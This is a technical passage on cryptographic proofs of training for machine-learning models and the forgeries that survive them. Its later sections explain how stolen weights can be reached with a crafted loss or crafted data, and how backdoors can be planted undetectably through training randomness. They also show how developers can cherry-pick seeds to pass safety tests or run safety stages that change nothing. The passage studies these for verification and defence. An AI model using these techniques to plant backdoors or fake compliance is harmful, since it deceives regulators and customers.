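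In a training chain, the verifier only has to check that neighbouring stage proofs contain the same commitment, such as c1. Knowledge soundness implies that whoever produced each proof must have had weights that open c1. If the two sets of weights differed, c1 would have two different openings, which the commitment scheme makes infeasible to find. Except with negligible probability, both proofs are therefore about exactly the same weights, with no tolerance for a mismatch between the stages.

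Each proof has to cover the weights at both the start and the end of its stage. The performance proof by Liang and colleagues covers only one set of weights, so it can describe the model at the end of a chain but cannot link two stages. *ZKPROV* (2025) includes a proof that the committed weight differences are the actual differences between a base model and a fine-tuned one. Such differences can be computed for any two models with the same architecture, so the chain also needs a proof that training produced them.

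A company that fine-tunes another company's secret model needs both the weights and the random number used in the commitment c1. If it has only the weights, it can make a new commitment, but then someone has to prove that both commitments contain the same weights.

A similar problem arises at the end of the chain, where customers want to know that the model answering their questions is the one from the training proof. Balan and colleagues note that proofs of training and proofs of a model's answers often convert weights to whole numbers differently, so the two commitments contain different numbers even if the developer is honest. Another proof can show that one set of numbers is the correct conversion of the other, though Balan and colleagues are unsure how efficient this would be. They cite one system, ZKAudit, whose training and answer proofs can be linked directly.

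### How the errors add up

A cryptographic chain of ten stages is false only if at least one stage is false. For the verifier to accept it, a false stage has to pass. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each proof has a soundness error of 2^−100, the total for ten stages is at most

10 × 2^−100 < 2^−96

Even with a million stages, the forger's chance of success would stay below 2^−80. As in the 2021 chain, the forger needs to break only one stage, but now even the weakest stage is extremely hard to break. Adding stages doesn't lower an honest prover's chance of passing them all either, as long as the proof system always accepts correct proofs.

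### Proofs that include earlier proofs

A customer who receives ten separate proofs has to check all ten and see every commitment between them. The kind of recursion used in Kaizen, called incrementally verifiable computation, avoids this. As *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) explains, some versions let a party continue from a certified state that someone else produced. So one company could extend another's proof without repeating its work.

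In *Proof-Carrying Data and Hearsay Arguments from Signature Cards*, Chiesa and Tromer developed a more general version for parties that do not trust each other. Each piece of data comes with a proof that its whole history followed a fixed rule. For a training chain, the rule could be that weights must either come from a published random seed or result from training on weights that already have a valid proof. The history may also branch, so the method could cover a model made by averaging two others.

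*PCC* (2026) applies recursion to digital credentials that one holder can delegate to another. The verifier sees the first and last states and one proof of constant size, but not the number of delegations or the steps between them. A training chain built this way would hide its intermediate commitments. If a regulator wanted to limit the number of stages or compare each intermediate model with a list of stolen ones, either check would have to be part of the rule inside the proof.

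Recursion also makes soundness harder to prove. The usual argument starts with a prover who produces a valid final proof, and constructs an extractor, an algorithm that recovers the witness from that prover. The witness contains the previous proof, so the extractor is itself a prover for the previous stage, and the argument can apply a second extractor to it. According to Chiesa, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Security Bounds for Proof-Carrying Data from Straightline Extractors*, each round may increase the size of the algorithm from n to n^c, where c is a constant. After d rounds the size is roughly

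n^(c^d)

If each round squares the extractor's size (c = 2), a prover of size one million leads to an extractor of size 10^12 after one round and 10^6144 after ten. An extractor that large can't be used to show what a real prover knows, so the argument works only for a small, fixed number of recursions. This is a gap in the security proof, not a known attack, and Chiesa and colleagues note that practitioners have disregarded it.

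A straightline extractor closes the gap for some proof systems. It reads the witness from a log of the prover's queries to an idealised hash function. Because it doesn't rerun the prover, its size doesn't grow out of control. Earlier analyses of this kind still multiplied the error of one proof by the number of recursive checks, but Chiesa and colleagues show that this factor is unnecessary. The extractor reconstructs the whole history from a single run of the forger. If the history is false, the extractor finds a stage whose proof passes although its statement is false. Anyone who can forge a chain can therefore forge a single proof with the same probability, however long the chain is.

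For one widely used type of hash-based proof, their bound is

q × κ + 4q² / 2^λ

where q is the number of hash queries the forger makes, κ is the error of the underlying protocol and λ is the hash length in bits. With 256-bit hashes and 2^80 queries, the second term is 2^−94. Neither term contains the number of stages.

Deployed systems use a real hash function instead of an idealised one, so this bound is not proven for them and serves only as guidance. Chiesa and colleagues conjecture that attacks on the real systems are no more effective than attacks on the idealised versions. Their result also doesn't cover some common types of proof, including those that rely on knowledge-of-exponent assumptions.

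*Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) constructs proofs whose length depends on the logarithm of the number of steps in the computation. Going from a million steps to a billion increases that logarithm by only 50%.

Another open question is whether someone could alter a published recursive proof to make a new valid one without knowing the witness. Abdolmaleki, Campanelli and colleagues (2025) call this unexplored in *On the Simulation-Extractability of Proof-Carrying Data*. It matters for a public chain, where attackers can study many proofs made by other people.

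### If one stage is only re-executed

Proving the base training of a large model is still impractical, so a developer might prove the short tuning stages and let an auditor re-execute parts of the rest. Suppose a three-stage chain has cryptographic proofs for the base and last stages, while an auditor spot-checks the middle one. If p is the probability that a false middle stage passes, the limit for the whole chain is

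2^−100 + p + 2^−100

which is practically p. With ten random draws and a tenth of the stage fabricated, p can be about 35%. For an interpolated record and a fixed tolerance, it is close to 1.

The two cryptographic proofs remain valid even if the middle stage is false. The last one still shows that training turned W2 into W3, but W2 could have any origin, so the proof for the base model provides no evidence about W3. Leaving the base stage to re-execution has a similar effect. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, for example, starts from a commitment to the initial weights, so a customer cannot learn from its proof how those weights were produced.

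Other people also have to trust the auditor's report, because they can't repeat the check without access to the weights and data.

A recursive proof could include the auditor's signature on a statement that W1 led to W2. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* studies this kind of proof more generally, where a computation relies on answers from an outside source and the proof confirms that the source signed them. The signature would prevent the developer from inventing the auditor's approval, but it would not make the approval correct. The paper also considers computations that can produce a false result only if a large share of the answers are wrong, which a few random checks would reveal. A training chain doesn't have this property, because one mistaken approval is enough to connect a model to a history it never had.

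## Which forgeries survive in a cryptographically proved chain?

Stochastic spoofs survive a sound proof because every step in them is a real training step. The proof does exclude structurally correct spoofs, which need at least one step that training could not have produced.

Choi and colleagues call the two requirements faithfulness and uniqueness. A record is faithful if the declared training produces the declared checkpoints. It is unique if the prover cannot find a second dataset and settings that would lead to the same final weights, however long the search takes. A stage proof with exact arithmetic establishes faithfulness but not uniqueness. It shows only that the prover knows a path from W1 to W2, which may not be how W2 was first produced.

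### One true step to any weights

Suppose the public statement is only that the prover knows a loss function, a learning rate and a dataset with which gradient descent turns W1 into W2. A forger who has stolen the weights W* can choose the loss

L(W) = ‖W − W*‖²

This is the squared distance to the stolen weights, and its gradient is 2(W − W*). With a learning rate of 1/2, a single step gives

new weights = W − ½ × 2(W − W*) = W*

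For example, if a weight is 0.30 and the stolen value is −0.20, the gradient is 1.0 and the step subtracts 0.5, which gives −0.20. Every other weight also reaches its stolen value in one step, wherever it starts. The factor of 2 in the gradient cancels the learning rate of ½, so the result is exact even in fixed-point arithmetic, and the forger can make a valid proof of the step. Limiting the learning rate to 0.1 would not help, because the forger could multiply the loss by five.

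Jia and colleagues expected a verifier to notice a loss function that refers to weights the training has not reached yet. But a zero-knowledge proof can keep the loss function private, in which case the verifier can't see that reference.

### The same step as ordinary regression

Publishing the loss formula does not always prevent forgery, because the forger can put the stolen weights in the data instead. For example, a linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, and its standard loss is the squared error.

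The forger makes one example per weight. Example i has a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else, and its label is the stolen model's weight i. The model's prediction for this example is its own weight i, so the sum of squared errors is again ‖W − W*‖². One step at a learning rate of 1/2 reaches W*.

Baker and colleagues describe a forger whose code copies checkpoints out of the data. In the forgery discussed here, the code is legitimate and only the data are unusual. An auditor who could see the data would recognise the pattern immediately, but a forger could also use ordinary inputs and label them with the stolen model's answers. As Choi and colleagues point out, a linear model then converges to nearly the same weights from any start, so a random start doesn't prevent the forgery. They also give a two-layer example in which all the weights converge to zero if the inputs cover the whole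 input space and every label is zero. Nobody appears to have a similar method for reaching arbitrary weights in a deep network.

### What the verifier has to fix

The statement being proved has to leave the prover as little choice as possible. The loss must be a public formula whose only private inputs are the weights and the committed data. Some losses also depend on a second model. For instance, preference tuning often penalises a model for drifting too far from a reference model. The statement must then tie the reference model to a commitment, normally the one for the stage's starting weights, because otherwise a forger could use the stolen model as the reference.

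The optimizer and the learning rates need the same treatment. Suppose the prover could choose a separate learning rate for every weight. A forger could then compute the genuine gradient g on genuine data and set the rate for weight i to

η_i = (W_i − W*_i) / g_i

If a weight has to fall by 0.5 and its gradient is 0.01, the rate is 50. With precise enough rates, one step again lands on W*, unless some gradient entry is exactly zero. Popular optimizers such as Adam also scale each weight's step separately, but they calculate the scale from earlier gradients, so the verifier only has to fix the formula and the starting state.

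A developer that considers its learning rates a trade secret could commit to them before training and prove that they follow a permitted schedule and stay within a permitted range.

The starting weights, batch order and all other random choices should come from a seed that the prover cannot choose. The prover also has to commit to the data before learning the seed, or it could adapt the data to the starting weights.

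*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* proposes a statement that fixes most of these things: a public starting model, a committed dataset, a declared training program and optimizer, and a rule for drawing batches. One version of the rule lets anyone repeat the draw, while another keeps the selected examples private.

### Can crafted data reach chosen weights?

If the statement fixes everything except the data, a forger needs a dataset on which genuine training ends at W*. A rough count, not taken from any of the papers, suggests that a single training step cannot reach W* for ResNet-20.

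A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 values of 8 bits each, so a batch of 128 images holds about 3.1 million bits. The labels add only a few hundred. The network's 270,000 weights, at 32 bits each, hold about 8.6 million bits. From a given start, the forger can therefore reach at most about 2^3,100,000 of the 2^8,600,000 possible settings of the weights, which is less than one in 10^1,600,000.

The count makes it extremely unlikely that a forger will reach the stolen weights unless something connects the forger's starting weights to them. It doesn't prove that they are out of reach, because the stolen weights are not a random draw from all possible settings.

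The count also depends on how much else the forger may choose. The table applies it to other choices in the ResNet-20 run.

| What the forger may choose | Bits of free choice |
|---|---|
| A 32-bit number that goes into the seed | 32 |
| An update rule of 10,000 characters | 80,000 |
| A 32-bit learning rate for each of the 78,000 steps | 2.5 million |
| One batch of 128 images, 8 bits per value | 3.1 million |
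| **Needed to specify all the weights** | **8.6 million** |
| Three batches of 128 images | 9.4 million |
| One batch of 128 images, 32 bits per value | 12.6 million |
| The order of the images in all 200 epochs | 86 million |
| All 50,000 images | 1.2 billion |

Three steps are enough to defeat the argument. A single step is enough if the circuit accepts unrounded pixel values, so the statement should require every pixel to be a whole number from 0 to 255. A forger who has to use the original images could still choose their order, which over 200 epochs provides about ten times as many bits as the weights contain. By contrast, an update rule within the 10,000-character limit that Baker and colleagues suggest is far too short to hide the weights in.

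Language models need more steps before the data hold as many bits as the weights. In the GPT-2 experiments by Choi and colleagues, a batch contained 491,520 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 7.7 million bits. The model's 124 million weights hold about 4 billion bits at 32 bits each, so the data reach that many bits after about 520 of the run's 18,000 steps.

Having more bits than the weights need doesn't mean that a suitable dataset exists or that anyone could find it. The seed rule also makes the search much harder because the forger can't tune an image to weights it already knows.

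A thief may not need to reach W* exactly, though. Training that ends close enough to W* gives a model that works about as well, and the thief can publish a valid proof for that model.

### Experiments with valid steps

To find out how hard it is to steer genuine training towards a stolen model, Fang and colleagues first checked whether a thief could get there by luck. The 30 distances they measured between independently trained models averaged 71.5 for ResNet-20 and 58.1 for ResNet-50, with very little variation.

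The ResNet-20 weights had an average length of 55.5. Two vectors of that length that are 71.5 apart differ in direction by about 80 degrees, while unrelated directions would differ by about 90. Independent runs therefore end up with very little in common, at least when compared weight by weight. The paper also reports a statistical test, but it only rules out an average distance of zero. The consistently large distances are better evidence that a thief would not reach the stolen weights by luck.

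The thief could also try to select training examples that move the model closer to the stolen weights. In the experiment described earlier, no single image did this for either network at any stage of training that Fang and colleagues tested, even though the model had learned from the stolen model's labels. A batch's update is the average of its examples' updates, so they conclude that choosing or reordering the training images cannot bring the model closer.

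This conclusion is safe only if the steps are very short. Suppose a model with two weights is at (0, 0) and the stolen weights are at (10, 0). One example moves the model to (0.1, 2) and another moves it to (0.1, −2). Both points are 10.1 from the stolen weights, so each example alone increases the distance. But a batch of both examples moves the model to (0.1, 0), which is 9.9 away, because the sideways movements cancel. Measuring how far each gradient points towards the stolen weights would avoid this problem.

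When Fang and colleagues tried synthetic data, reducing the distance to W* tended to raise the training loss. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove such an attack impossible, but they believe no current algorithm can produce a valid record for a stolen deep network with less computation than training requires.

### What would count as a cheap forgery

Fang and colleagues were looking for an algorithm they define as a c-cheap proof algorithm, where c is less than 1. Let E be the average computation needed to produce an honest record that ends in the weights W_T. A c-cheap proof algorithm receives the dataset and W_T and produces fully valid records ending in W_T, using less than c × E computation on average. If an honest run takes 78,000 steps, for example, a 0.1-cheap algorithm must average fewer than 7,800.

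They can't show whether such an algorithm exists, but they show that its records would be unusual. In the simplest case, the forger's cost is always the same. The probability that an honest run is equally cheap is then at most

Var / (E² × (1 − c)²)

where Var is the variance of the honest cost. Suppose the honest cost has a standard deviation of 5% of E, and c is 0.5. The limit is then 0.05² / 0.5², or 1%. To have a two-in-three chance of producing such a cheap record, an honest trainer would have to repeat the training at least 110 times. A verifier could therefore treat unusually cheap records as suspicious.

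The paper's general formula includes a term for variation in how much work the forger must do, but the term has the wrong sign, so variation strengthens the limit when it should weaken it.

A more serious gap is that the definition, read literally, measures the computation in the finished record rather than in the search that found it. If a forger quickly found a valid record of normal length, the forgery would therefore not count as requiring little computation, although this is exactly what a verifier should worry about.

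Nobody has proved that it's impossible to produce a valid record with little computation, and cryptography doesn't settle the question. A forger who finds such a record and has enough compute to prove every step gets a valid proof.

### Who trained first

A stage proof doesn't show when the training took place or who did it first. In the 2021 scheme, hardware noise prevented anyone from reproducing a run exactly, even with the owner's data and seed. But fixed-point arithmetic always produces the same weights from the same data, settings and seed, so an employee who copied all three could repeat the training and obtain a valid proof for the same weights under another name.

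The timestamps that Jia and colleagues proposed are therefore still needed. In a proved chain, the owner can timestamp the commitment to the final weights. The statement should also include the owner's identity, or someone else could copy the proof and claim it as their own.

A timestamp shows only that a commitment existed by a certain date. The seed could include the hash of a new blockchain block to show that training did not begin before that block was created. This would prevent a developer from presenting an old run as a new one. But whoever publishes first would still get the earlier timestamp, even if someone else trained first.

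A thief can avoid a dispute over identical weights by training a new model to imitate the stolen one. The training steps are genuine and the new weights match nothing the owner published, so the thief can obtain a valid proof. Only the origin of the training labels would reveal the theft.

### Whether the data were clean

A proof that a developer trained on committed data is valid even if the data contain poisoned examples. It rules out training on undeclared data, which the tests by Choi and colleagues could miss in small amounts. But an attacker can include the poisoned examples in the committed data and rely on nobody being able to inspect them.

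Auditors can test committed data without seeing it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how ZKAudit does this in two stages. The developer first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed dataset. Auditors can later request the result of any function they choose, such as a count of the images that contain a certain symbol. This works well if the auditor knows what to look for.

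*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also commits to a list of the data's sources and licences. It can prove that training used no more than a permitted share of data from any source, provided the list is correct.

### Backdoors in the random numbers

An attacker can plant a backdoor without faking training steps or poisoning the data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that controlling the random numbers used in training can be enough. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a model that decides on loan applications. The company can later sell applicants a tiny change to their details, such as new last digits for the loan amount, that makes the model approve the loan.

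One of their constructions uses random Fourier features, a method that converts each input into a list of randomly chosen features and trains a simple classifier on them. The dishonest company follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, but draws the features from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can change the model's answer for any input by altering the input slightly. If a certain lattice problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, no one without the pattern can efficiently distinguish the model from an honest one, even with access to the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

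A proof that the company ran the training algorithm correctly would therefore be valid. A statistical test of the starting weights, like the one in the 2021 scheme, would not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues give three possible remedies: the verifier supplies the random numbers, the company proves that it drew them correctly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. They note that these remedies work only if the customer specifies the training algorithm. If the company also contributes the expertise and designs the training, the customer has much less control.

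The proofs of these results cover random Fourier features and a similar network with one hidden layer. They leave open whether the attack extends to other popular training methods.

Another construction by Goldwasser and colleagues edits a finished model and uses digital signatures to hide the backdoor. A proved training stage could not include that edit, but an unproved base model could already contain it. They show that such a backdoor can survive further gradient descent, so proving the later tuning stages does not make an unproved base model safe.

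### Choosing among honest runs

A developer can also select a seed without designing it, by training with several seeds and proving only the best run. Choi and colleagues let the developer choose a 32-bit number that forms part of the seed, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. This allows about 4.3 billion seeds.

Trying 4.3 billion seeds would hardly help a forger who wants to start near the stolen weights. The best of these random starts would be less than 1% closer than a typical one, because random directions in 270,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. But a few seeds are enough to select a flattering result. If one run in 20 passes a safety test by luck, a developer needs 20 attempts on average to get a pass.

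The developer can get even more seeds by slightly changing the dataset, so it is safer for the verifier to supply a random number after the developer commits to the data. The verifier also has to register every attempt, as Liu and Sharma require.

### Stages that change nothing

Suppose a regulator requires a developer to train its model on a safety dataset, and the developer uses a learning rate of one millionth. Typical updates then round to zero in fixed-point arithmetic, as calculated earlier. The developer can prove that it ran 1,000 training steps on the required data, even though W2 is identical to W1. The commitments c1 and c2 don't reveal this, because they contain different random numbers and so look unrelated.

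A minimum learning rate would prevent this version. But if the developer may choose the examples, it can pick ones that the model already answers almost perfectly, so that their gradients are close to zero. It could also add a later stage that reverses the safety training, and each stage would still have a valid proof.

The regulator therefore needs evidence about the result as well. The developer could prove that the weights moved by at least a certain distance, but that movement might not have been useful. A proof that the final model performs well on a test chosen afterwards, like the one by Liang and colleagues, would be more informative. The proof has to cover the last model in the chain, since a later stage could undo the training.

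### Which weaknesses remain

The table assumes that every stage has a cryptographic proof. "Only if fixed" means the chain removes the weakness only if the verifier fixes the relevant part of the statement in advance.

| Weakness | Assumption it broke | In a proved chain |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolated checkpoints with a near-zero learning rate | A fixed tolerance separates honest steps from false ones | Removed |
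| Altered images that keep the weights almost still (Attacks II and III) | A fixed tolerance separates honest steps from false ones | Removed |
| False intervals outside the top Q | The largest updates represent the rest | Removed |
| Two honest runs joined by one false step | Spot checks will find a false step | Removed |
| A small direct edit to the weights | Spot checks will find a false step | Removed |
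| Small amounts of undeclared data | Extra training leaves visible traces | Removed |
| Substitute batches with nearly the same update | Only the true data fit the checkpoints | Removed |
| Substitute batches with exactly the same update | Only the true data fit the checkpoints | Only if fixed: data and batch selection |
| Interpolation within an allowance for GPU rounding | The proof covers the arithmetic used in training | Only if fixed: no allowance |
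| A circuit with missing or loose equations | The equations describe the promised training | Only if fixed: a correct circuit |
| Starting weights sorted to resemble the stolen ones | A statistical test can recognise a random start | Only if fixed: source of the seed |
| Stolen weights presented as a lucky start | The starting weights have a known origin | Only if fixed: public seed or earlier proof |
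| Stages or segments that do not join | Separately valid parts form one run | Only if fixed: matching commitments |
| A chosen starting velocity | The weights are the whole state of the training | Only if fixed: optimizer state |
| A loss, update rule or learning rates aimed at the stolen weights | A genuine training step is a step of learning | Only if fixed: the training procedure |
| Training code that copies checkpoints from the data | The declared program trains the model | Only if fixed: the training procedure |
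| A backdoor planted through the random numbers | The trainer draws the random numbers honestly | Only if fixed: source of the seed |
| Selection of the best of many runs | The proved run is typical | Only if fixed: seed and registered attempts |
| A valid sequence found cheaply from the stolen weights | Knowing the final weights does not make a valid path cheaper | Left open: no known attack on deep networks |
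| A new model trained to imitate the stolen one | A new training run means an independent model | Left |
| A second proof for the same weights | Whoever has a proof trained the model first | Left: needs timestamps |
| Poisoned data that the developer declares | Committed data are harmless | Left: needs a data audit |
| A stage that changes nothing, or that a later stage reverses | Completed training has a lasting effect | Left: needs a test of the final model |
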